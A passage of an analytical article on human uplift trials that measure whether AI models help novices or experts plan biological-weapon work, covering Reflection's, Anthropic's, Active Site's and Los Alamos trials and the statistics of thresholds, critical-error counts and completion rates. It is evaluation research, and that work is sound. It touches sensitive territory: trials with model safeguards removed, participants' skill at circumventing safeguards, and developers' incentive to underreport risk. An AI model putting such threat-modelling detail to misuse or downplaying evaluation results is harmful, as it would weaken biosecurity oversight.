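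RAND's trial had less of this problem. Its scale started at 1, and the twelve main teams scored between 1.98 and 5.11, so one unworkable plan could score higher than another. RAND's teams also had some background in biology and far more time. Reflection deliberately used complete novices to test whether such people could become dangerous, but most of them could not score at all on its task and rubric. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon avoided part of this problem by excluding people with no relevant training.

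Floor effects matter most when an average score is used as a warning. Later models could bring novices closer to the threshold while their scores in a trial like Reflection's stay at zero. The average may then not rise until some participants are already doing well.

### One score of 56

Reflection treated the score of 56 as an outlier, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. One person in ten can dominate an average, and that person may have had unusual knowledge or luck. One expert may also have graded generously. The median, or an average without the top score, better describes what a typical novice can do with Kimi than the full average of 6.6.

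But misuse risk may not come from typical novices. If a few capable users account for most of the people who could succeed, discarding the highest score removes the most important observation. Here, a person with no scientific background, working for five hours with a freely available model, did far better than the other nineteen participants. The median is especially unsuitable for finding such people, because it would still have been zero if four of the ten Kimi users had written perfect plans.

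Reflection did not state the success threshold needed to choose between these readings, and the 80/20 weighting makes it hard to guess how close 56 was to success. If the score is out of 100, a plan could earn 56 points by meeting 70% of the weighted indicators, even if it failed at the first stage and made no progress through the sequence, and it might need only one correction. A plan that met 56% of the indicators and got 56% of the way through would earn the same score but might need many corrections.

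Reflection's rubric also left out several key indicators because publishing a complete list might have been dangerous, so even a score of 100 would not have shown that a plan was complete. Experts could still have judged separately whether the top plan would have worked, or how many corrections it needed. Gupta and colleagues argued that controlled trials are hard to interpret unless researchers specify the threshold in advance. That applies strongly here, because anyone who sets the threshold now already knows the score of 56 and could choose a threshold that supports the conclusion they want.

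A threshold would show whether the plan was dangerous, but not whether Kimi was responsible. The same person might have scored just as well with Beam or a search engine. RAND investigated this for its own highest scorers by reading their chat logs and talking to them. It concluded that their biology score came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature and that their skill at getting round safeguards had not helped. Reflection published no comparable account of the person who scored 56. The chat log and the person's background would be the obvious things to examine first, and a larger trial could then show how common such people are.

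Reflection nevertheless wrote that it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". That does not follow. The small sample and one extreme result are reasons to call the trial inconclusive, and Reflection's own list of limitations supports that reading.

### Compared with what?

A more basic problem with the conclusion is that everyone in the trial worked with a model. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi, so it could estimate how much more or less Beam helped than Kimi, but not how much either helped compared with a search engine.

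Suppose 1% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 10% would succeed with either model. The risk difference between the models would be zero, but each model would add 9 percentage points over the internet alone. A trial that compared only the two models could not detect that increase, however many people took part.

Reflection chose the comparison because it judges *marginal risk*, the risk that a new model adds to what is already available. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which in its safety framework means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. The comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to release Beam, because Kimi was already public and someone refused access to Beam could have used Kimi instead. But the rating can't show that either model is safe, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency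 to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). If every developer compared its new model only with the last one released, the total risk could grow substantially through increases that each looked immaterial.

If Kimi's help produced the score of 56, Kimi is the more worrying model and Beam looks better by comparison. If the person's own ability produced it, Beam looks better only because that person happened to be assigned to the Kimi group.

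### What zero successes can rule out

When nobody in a group succeeds, the best single estimate of the crossing probability is zero, but the true probability could be a good deal higher. If each person succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that all $n$ people fail is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this has fallen to 5%:

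$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten people, the bound is 26%, because if 26% of such people could succeed, a group of ten would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. For larger groups the bound is close to $3/n$, so halving it takes about twice as many people.

| Number who all failed | Example | Upper bound on crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | RAND's internet-only teams | 53% |
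| 8 | RAND's main teams with a model | 31% |
| 10 | Reflection's Beam users | 26% |
| 25 | A group the size of OpenAI's | 11% |
| 59 | | 5% |
| 299 | | 1% |

The risk difference can't exceed the crossing probability in the AI arm, so the same bounds apply to it. Righetti proposed a 10-point increase among science graduates as a threshold. To rule out an increase that large from the count alone, a trial would need at least 29 people in the AI arm, and all of them would have to fail. Neither RAND nor Reflection came close to that number, and Reflection's participants were not science graduates.

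If the plan that scored 56 would have worked, Reflection's Kimi group had one success in ten rather than none. The upper bound on its success rate then rises from 26% to 39%, and the lower bound is 0.5%. All these bounds apply only to people like the participants, working under the same conditions. An attacker with months to work, or with a version of Beam stripped of its safeguards, could do better.

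A count of failures ignores how badly people failed. RAND's eight main teams with a model averaged 3.30, well below 7, with a standard deviation of 0.99. A bell curve with those values gives about a 0.01% probability of crossing 7. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the average and spread from eight scores raises this to about 0.5%. That is far below the 31% bound from the count, but it assumes the highest scores follow a bell curve, and eight teams are too few to check that. Reflection's scores can't tighten its bound in the same way, because nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and a zero doesn't show how far someone was from success.

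## Anthropic's plan-writing trials: from a ratio of average scores to a count of critical errors

Two failed plans can be very different distances from working. One way to measure that distance is to count each plan's *critical errors*, the flaws that would each make it fail if nobody corrected them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came to rely on such counts after first judging its trials by dividing one average score by another. Its trials are a large part of the public record. When Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers, only Anthropic got credit for one. (OpenAI had run its trials on older models.)

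### The trials of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic described a trial in the system card (the developer's published report on testing a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and each of the other arms also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Two contractors supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

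| | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical error, including those with Opus 4.

In an earlier round, reported in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card of February 2025, participants had 12 hours across two days. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%, so both ratios were about 2.1. Here too, nobody in either arm wrote a convincing plan without critical errors, so even an employee's plan that scored 91% would have failed as written. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* makes the same point about the best plan written with the company's newest model at the time.

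### Where the figures of 5 and 2.8 came from

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. It attributed both numbers to "threat analysis" but did not publish the derivation. It also did not publish the probabilistic model that it said produced its best estimates of how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company withheld details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts. It lists some of the uncertain inputs, including the number of potential attackers and how long someone would need access to a model.

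Such a derivation probably uses a formula like Anterola and colleagues', in which five times the probability of success means five times the expected harm, other things being equal. A developer can estimate the expected harm without AI, decide how much expected harm it will tolerate, and divide the second number by the first to get a limit on the ratio of the probabilities of success with and without AI. But Anthropic applied its limits to the ratio of average scores.

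According to the 3.7 Sonnet card, the analysis behind the 5 and the 2.8 concerned uplift in a "real-world" trial. Anthropic then applied similar thresholds to scores on written plans, "in order to be conservative", because writing a plan doesn't require hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence. This reasoning works if the ratio of scores is at least as large as the ratio of success probabilities, which is not guaranteed. In the invented group whose average went from 3 to 5, the scores rose by a factor of 1.7, well within the acceptable range, while the success probability rose by a factor of at least 43.

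Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out a simpler problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). The line for significant risk was five times the control average, which was 25% in the Opus 4 trial, and five times that is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio in that trial was 4, so no model could have reached the line. The control averages in the 3.7 Sonnet trials were also too high for a model to reach it. In practice, models could reach only the 2.8 line, which corresponds to a score of 70% when the control average is 25%.

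The Opus 4 card gave an alternative to the 5× threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the gain divided by the AI arm's score, which would make it equivalent to the 5× threshold, since $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. The more natural reading, a gain of 80 percentage points, was also impossible from a starting score of 25%, because it would require a score of 105%.

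### What a ratio of averages leaves open

In the Opus 4 trial, scores averaged 25% without the model and 63% with it, a ratio of 2.5. That ratio could arise if everyone with the model scored 63%, in which case nobody wrote a perfect plan. It could also arise if 51% of the people with the model wrote perfect plans and the rest scored 25%.

The reported spread helps distinguish the two cases. Anthropic does not explain its ± figures, but they look like standard deviations, and a group split between scores of 25% and 100% would have a standard deviation of about 37 points rather than the reported 13. Every participant also made a critical error. This evidence, which the 2.53 ratio does not capture, puts Opus 4 near the first case, in which plans improved broadly but still would not have worked.

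A low control average also inflates the ratio. Each row below has the same mean gain as the Opus 4 trial, 38 points.

| Control average | Average with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 47% | 5.2 |
| 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 88% | 1.8 |

The first row exceeds the threshold for significant risk and the last is well within the acceptable range, though the plans in the last row are far better. Anthropic's other criteria in the 3.7 Sonnet card would rank them the opposite way. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80% with the model would indicate dangerous capability, and that scores below 50% suggested several key steps were wrong. A model could therefore pass on one criterion and fail on the other, depending on how well the control arm did.

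A ratio also depends on where the rubric puts zero. If Deloitte had added an easy section that gave everyone another 10 points, the Opus 4 averages would have been 35% and 73% and the ratio 2.1. Nobody's ability would have changed, and neither would the mean gain. Similarly, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53 under an updated rubric, while the threshold stayed at 2.8.

### Counting the errors instead

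From late 2025, Anthropic's cards gave more attention to a harder trial. It was meant to test whether a model had the higher level of capability needed to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. People with doctorates wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric that allowed up to 18 critical errors. The Claude Opus 4.5 card lists two results that Anthropic had registered in advance as important signals: a ratio of average scores above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors (a quarter of the maximum) in the AI arm.

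| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Ratio to control | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 40% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 67% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 met neither signal, though it came very close to the first. Dividing its average score by its ratio gives a control average of 33.9%. If the control arm had averaged 33.3%, the ratio would have been just over 2.

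The extra days probably mattered more than that. Control participants in the Opus 4 trial averaged about 27%, calculated by the same division, so the later control group scored higher. The mean gain rose by nearly half, from about 22 points with Opus 4 to 33 with Opus 4.5, but the ratio rose by only 8%. If people with Opus 4.5 had gained the same 33 points over the earlier control average, the ratio would have been 2.2 and the signal would have fired. Anthropic was right to estimate each gain against that trial's own control arm, but this does not make ratios from trials of different lengths comparable.

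In the next card, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the ratio as a criterion for this trial and lowered the critical-error threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, a tenth of the maximum. It said, after further analysis and consultation with experts, that the new threshold better represented the obstacles people face in turning a complex protocol into physical work. Participants with Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged a score of 52% and 6.6 critical errors, which was worse than the Opus 4.5 group had done in four days. (The card gives that earlier group's results as 61% and 5.6 errors, slightly different from before, without explaining the revision.) Opus 4.6 is newer and generally stronger, so its group's worse plans suggest that the time allowed and the particular people recruited can substantially change these averages.

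In a later trial, participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors and produced no complete protocols, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of that model's card. The only available figure for the internet-only arm is 11.6, from an unofficial wiki, jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*. If that is right, participants with the model averaged about 7 fewer critical errors than those with only the internet, but still produced no complete protocols.

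### From an average count to a chance of success

Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.5 card that even one critical error would probably make a protocol unworkable. Attackers could find and correct some of their errors, though, so a plan with one is not worthless. Suppose that each critical error has a one-half chance of being corrected, independently of the others. A plan with $k$ errors then succeeds with probability

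$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

Going from six errors to four raises the probability of success from 1.6% to 6.3%, or about 5 percentage points. Going from two errors to none raises it from 25% to 100%, or 75 points. Both changes multiply the probability by four, but the second adds sixteen times as many successes. Removing the last errors therefore adds the most successes, and the average number of errors can fall steadily while the probability of success barely rises until few errors remain.

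The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed one-half chance of correcting each error. A skilled group that corrects each error with probability 0.8 succeeds 26% of the time when its plan has six errors and 41% when it has four. A group that corrects only one error in ten has almost no chance with six or four errors, and a 1% chance with two.

As with average scores, a group's average number of errors can't be used directly in the formula. A better approximation treats the 18 possible errors as independent and equally likely. With an average of $m$ errors, the share of plans with none is $(1 - m/18)^{18}$, and the share that succeed after corrections is $(1 - m/36)^{18}$.

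| Average critical errors | Source of the figure | Plans with none | Successes if half of errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | Opus 4 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 6.6 | Opus 4.6 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 5.8 | Opus 4.5 | 0.09% | 4% |
| 4.5 | Original line | 0.6% | 9% |
| 4.3 | Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 10% |
| 1.8 | Revised line | 15% | 40% |

These figures are illustrative and don't estimate what any model enables, but they help explain the change in threshold. Almost no plan would work as written at an average of 4.5 critical errors, while about one in seven would at 1.8. Someone concerned with plans that work without further correction could reasonably prefer the stricter threshold, while someone who wants warning before that point could reasonably prefer the old one.

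### Whether critical errors are independent

Independence is convenient, and it is probably wrong in several ways that don't all push in the same direction.

People differ in skill, and a person who can correct one error can probably correct others. Suppose half of all attackers correct each error with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average probability is still one half, but the results change a lot.

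| Critical errors in the plan | Everyone corrects half | Half correct 90%, half correct 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When half the people using a plan are skilled, a plan with six errors is much more dangerous than the simple formula implies, because the skilled half can often succeed despite the errors. Removing the last two errors still raises the success rate by 59 percentage points, compared with 6 for removing the first two.

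Errors can also share a cause. Suppose six errors all follow from two misunderstandings, and correcting a misunderstanding fixes every error that followed from it. If each correction has a 50% chance of being made, the plan has a 25% chance of success, compared with 1.6% if all six errors had to be corrected independently. A raw count of errors would therefore understate the plan's chance of success, because it needs only two corrections.

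Other kinds of dependence make success less likely. Time and materials used to correct one error are not available for the next. A group with the resources to correct exactly three errors would fail with a plan that had six or four errors and succeed with one that had two, so there would again be a sharp threshold. A model may also help people avoid only the errors that are easy to correct. Suppose a plan has two errors that people correct with probability 0.75 and four that they correct with probability 0.375, so that the average is again 0.5. If the model removes the two easy errors, the chance of success rises from 1.1% to 2.0%. The independent formula, which treats all errors alike, would have predicted a rise to 6.3%.

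The model could also help people correct errors, since a person who keeps it open while working can ask why a step failed. If AI reduces the number of errors from six to four and raises the chance of correcting each one from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of success rises from 1.6% to 24%. A trial that ends when the participant hands in a plan measures only the reduction in errors.

An average also doesn't show how errors cluster in particular plans. An average of 6.6 errors could mean that every plan had six or seven, or that one plan in ten had none and the rest averaged 7.3. An average of 1.8 could come from a group in which a fifth of plans had one error and the rest had two. Anthropic's revised threshold is better placed, but it is still an average, so a group containing working plans can miss it and a group containing none can meet it.

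Error counts for each plan would help show whether errors were independent. If they were, an average of 6.6 out of 18 would come with a standard deviation of no more than about 2. A much larger spread would show that errors cluster in some people's plans. It would also help to know how often each pair of errors occurred together. Anthropic's written results for the virology trial give averages, but not the best plan's count or the number of plans with no errors. For the planning trials of early 2025, Anthropic did say that every plan had at least one error, but groups of about ten are too small to show that error-free plans are rare.

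### How a result becomes a decision

Anthropic calls the set of safeguards attached to each capability threshold an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 is attached to the lower threshold, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and ASL-4 to the higher one, which concerns state programmes. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stronger safeguards apply if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

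That rule explains why similar findings about critical errors led to different decisions. Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 and cited the critical errors in every plan as a reason to think that uplift was limited. Every participant with Opus 4 also made critical errors, and the ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8 that was supposed to keep risk acceptable, but Anthropic said the result was close enough that it could not rule out ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70, without them.

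The sample sizes support that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each arm had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from about 1.8 to 4.1, well above the 2.8 threshold at its upper end. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.7, just below the threshold. Anthropic didn't report confidence intervals, but a developer that has to show a model is *sufficiently far below* a threshold should look at the upper end of the interval rather than the estimate.

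The trial was only one reason for the decision, and perhaps not the main one. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary, because it wanted to be ready early and to practise. Opus 4 also did better on other biology tests, and some outside testers told the company that the model behaved unlike any they had tried. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them and might remove them later.

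For ASL-4, Anthropic came to rely mainly on uplift trials and on experts who probed the model directly, because by Opus 4.6 the automated tests had mostly stopped distinguishing between models. Alongside the virology protocol, it ran a trial in which twenty molecular biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours on reports about novel biological workflows. The preregistered criterion required both a significant difference between the arms and full success by at least some participants. The AI arm scored about twice as high as the control arm, but graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards, but warned that the margin was narrowing.

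That two-part criterion is the most sensible in the series because it requires both an improvement and successes. A doubling of scores among plans that all fail would not meet it.

The changed threshold in the virology trial deserves scrutiny, because a developer that moves a registered threshold as its models approach it weakens the reason for registering one. In Anthropic's favour, the Opus 4.5 card had already called the threshold of 4.5 errors highly conservative and said that it might change, and Opus 4.6 met neither the old threshold nor the new one. Mythos Preview's 4.3 errors would have met the old threshold but are more than twice the new one.

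It is less clear what the old signal would have triggered, because Anthropic had also revised its policy and renamed its thresholds by then. *Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same unofficial site as the summary of the trial, reports that Anthropic judged the model to have probably crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's reasons for the second judgement were the model's poor scientific originality, over-complicated designs and weak judgement of feasibility. In a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. These reasons concern whether plans would work, and a fall in errors from 6.6 to 4.3 did not outweigh them.

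Later releases rely on comparison between models. The summary of the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), introduces the policy tests by saying that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Fable 5 had its own restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic, worried about biological misuse, sent a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Comparison with a predecessor has the same weakness as Reflection's comparison with Kimi unless the baseline is fixed. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 did specify a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023.

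### Epoch AI's criticism and Anthropic's later account

Besides the impossible 125%, Ho and Berg objected that readers could not tell where the thresholds came from or what earned marks. Anthropic had not published the rubric, so readers had to take the company's word for what the trial measured. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy is necessary when a rubric could help an attacker. But the range of possible scores is hardly dangerous information, and the card omitted that too. They added that developers have an incentive to test weakly or underreport, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. They also suggested that outside evaluators might deserve more trust.

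Anthropic drew these complaints partly because it had disclosed more than its competitors. Ho and Berg counted ten kinds of biological test in the Opus 4 card and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Anthropic had also said that it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners, which addresses part of the concern about trust but doesn't help public readers. Despite their doubts, Ho and Berg thought the ASL-3 decision was largely justified. In their view, the tests did not demonstrate that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they made it plausible enough that nobody could rule it out.

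Anthropic discussed the trial again in September 2025, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* The essay does not mention Epoch, and it neither derives nor repeats the 5 and the 2.8. It states that people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control arm and made substantially fewer critical errors. It calls written trials imperfect proxies and claims only that they show the "underlying plausibility" of AI giving a non-expert better help than the internet does. This claim is more modest than a ratio given to two decimal places, and the trial supports it.

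Counting critical errors fixed one problem that Ho and Berg had complained about. A count out of 18 has a known range, and a score of zero means that the graders found no flaw they expected to be fatal. But the origin of the 1.8 threshold is about as unclear as that of the 2.8 threshold.

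## The eight-week laboratory trial: further progress without more completions

Participants in Anthropic's trials only had to submit a plan, so the trials didn't test whether they could carry it out. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and counted how many finished a set of harmless stand-in tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that participants with AI got further through almost every task than those without it, but no more of them completed the whole sequence.

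### Tasks, arms and blinding

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them in a biological science, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, which had only the internet. The AI arm could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the control arm's access to AI tools, and only four of its members later admitted to using one.

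The five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were to measure out small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so the products could not combine into anything dangerous. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. Participants could work on several tasks at once, but had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce virus.

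Hong and colleagues preregistered their primary outcome, the share of each arm that completed all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different arms, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used AI. The criteria were mostly instrument readings, which avoids the concern that graders might favor a fluent plan. Participants who dropped out were counted as failures.

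### Results by task

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI. The P-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test for an advantage to AI, so it is high partly because the AI arm did slightly worse.

| | With AI | Without AI | Risk difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 points | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
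| Cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 points | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 points | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 points | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.759 |

Cell culture was the task on which the difference between the arms came closest to statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). Some caution is needed because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding people who attended fewer sessions loses some of the protection of random assignment. But the benefit on this task is probably real, because the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

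The AI arm led on two of the three core tasks but trailed on completing the whole sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that the probability of completing the sequence is a product of the probabilities for each task, so one or two lucky people can swing the result. Multiplying the three core rates in the table gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, which would put the AI arm ahead. The actual completion rates were higher in both arms because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks. This happened slightly more often in the control arm, and with only nine completions in total, that was enough to put the control arm ahead.

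### Pooling the tasks

Because there were so few completions to compare, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so the estimates for tasks with few successes also draw on data from the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

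The same model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw counts give 0.79. The difference comes from borrowing information across tasks, so the 1.32 depends on the assumption that AI helps with cloning roughly as much as it helps with cell culture.

(The 1.42 is easy to misread. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, presents it as an improvement in step-by-step advancement, but it refers to success on whole tasks. The evidence about steps comes from a separate analysis.)

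### How ordinal regression uses the steps

Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 ordered steps and recorded how far each participant got. A larger share of the AI arm reached 21 of the 22. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently counting only the core tasks.)

A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. They come from four tasks attempted by the same 153 people. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so an arm that leads at the start will tend to keep leading.

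The ordinal regression handles this better, because it uses one result for each person on each task, the furthest step reached. It treats the steps as ordered but does not assume that they are equally far apart, which an average score does. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so that a 75% chance is odds of 3. If $Y$ is the furthest step a person reaches and $k$ is any step in the task, the model says

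$$\frac{P(Y \ge k)}{P(Y < k)}\ \text{with AI} \;=\; \text{OR} \times \frac{P(Y \ge k)}{P(Y < k)}\ \text{without AI}$$

For each task, AI multiplies the odds by an odds ratio, OR, that is the same at every step $k$. The probability that the odds ratio exceeds 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

This assumption makes the method sensitive, because people who fail early still contribute information, whereas they all look the same in a count of completions. But it also means that evidence about early steps is used as evidence about the last one. If AI helped people begin a task but not finish it, the model would combine the two results into one moderately encouraging number. Something like this may have happened in cloning, where the AI arm led at six steps and trailed at the seventh.

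### What the same odds ratio gives at a low baseline

The final counts for cell culture, 53 of 77 against 42 of 76, give an odds ratio of about 1.8. In the core sequence, a completion rate of 6.6% is odds of 0.070, and multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.126, or a rate of about 11%. The same odds ratio that added 13.6 points in cell culture would therefore add less than 5 points here, because so few people were near completion.

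A trial would need roughly 475 people in each arm, about six times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small with a one-sided 5% test. In a trial of the actual size, the AI arm would have a lower success rate than the control arm about 12% of the time, even if AI raised the underlying rate from 6.6% to 11%. Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation from the control arm's results, and put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at 36% and a tripling at 73%.

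The null result is therefore compatible with AI having helped as much on the whole sequence as it did on cell culture. The other tasks offer a rough check on whether it did. The next table applies the cell-culture odds ratio to each control rate.

| | Without AI | Predicted with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus production | 11.8% | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 11.2% | 10.4% |
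| Cloning | 18.4% | 28.8% | 15.6% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 11.2% | 5.2% |

Virus production and RNA measurement fit well, so a low baseline is enough to explain their small gains. Cloning doesn't fit.

Judging by the chat logs, this may be because the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes on cloning, which required them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Nobody can complete the task sequence without cloning, so models that fail at cloning can add few completions, even if they help a lot with other tasks.

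We can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right, because the odds ratios for cell culture and cloning, 1.8 and 0.8, could differ this much by chance (the P-value is about 0.15, treating the tasks as independent). The logs give reason to take the wrong answers seriously, and both explanations may be partly right. If the low baseline hid a real effect on completion, a larger trial with the same models would detect it. If the wrong answers were the obstacle, a larger trial would find little effect until the models improved at that one task, after which completions might rise quickly.

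### Further along, or stuck further along

Hong and colleagues thought the extra progress was meaningful even without extra completions. Novices had to research an approach and identify what they needed before they could do any useful work, and many never got that far. People who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually than people who fail at the beginning. On this view, eight weeks was too short to show the full benefit.

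One way to test the idea is to check what happened to the participants who came close to finishing a task. Each task had a registered milestone fairly late in the sequence.

| | With AI: reached milestone | With AI: completed task | Without AI: reached milestone | Without AI: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 53 | 49 | 42 |
| Cloning | 22 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| RNA measurement | 14 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

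In cell culture, nine more people reached the milestone with AI than without it, and eleven more completed the task, so the further progress led to more completions. In RNA measurement, seven more reached the milestone with AI, but only three more finished. In cloning, four more reached the milestone with AI, but two fewer finished. Ten people with AI reached the cloning milestone but did not finish, compared with four without it.

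The numbers are small, and the people who reached a milestone are no longer a random sample of their arm. AI may have helped weaker participants get that far, in which case a lower finishing rate among them doesn't mean that AI hindered anyone. Staff released RNA measurement only in the 23rd session, so another month might well have let more people finish it. Extra time would matter less for cloning, which had been open since early in the trial.

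(The table omits virus production because its milestone was not a true halfway point. Ten people in each arm reached it, but 14 people with AI completed the task. The analysis of steps used a more lenient cut-off instead, and only on that cut-off was the AI arm ahead at the intermediate stage.)

Some of the early progress is also weak evidence that participants were nearer to success. They could complete seven of the 22 steps by reporting that they had started a task or by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. A model that confidently recommended the wrong materials would therefore move people forward on this scale. Reaching these steps may show only that AI makes novices more willing to try, though that could still matter outside a trial, where the number of attempts isn't fixed.

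A much smaller trial offers limited evidence on what happens when people can try again. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task with harmless bacteria. None had worked in a wet lab before. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one of five succeeded without AI and three of five with it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three without AI and four with it. A final chemical test confirmed the intended product for two without AI and three with it.

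The gap halved when everyone tried again, as one would expect if AI mostly makes people succeed sooner. With ten people, this could easily be chance. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the second attempts were not purely their own work. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the pilot underpowered and argued that such trials should aim to describe how AI helps and where it fails, not to reach statistical significance. They recommended letting people attempt each segment of a task even if they failed the previous one, so that researchers can see how they handle the last steps even when most have failed an earlier one.

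They also recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because AI can't improve much on a task that most people already manage. Active Site's experience shows the drawback of this advice. A near-zero baseline is good for detecting a dramatic effect, such as ten successes against none, but poor for detecting a moderate one. An odds ratio of 1.8 adds the most percentage points when success rates are around one half, as they were in cell culture.

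### Planned, forecast and actual rates

Active Site had not intended the baseline to be so low. Its planners and the experts who forecast the result had all expected far more people to finish.

| Completion of the core sequence | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
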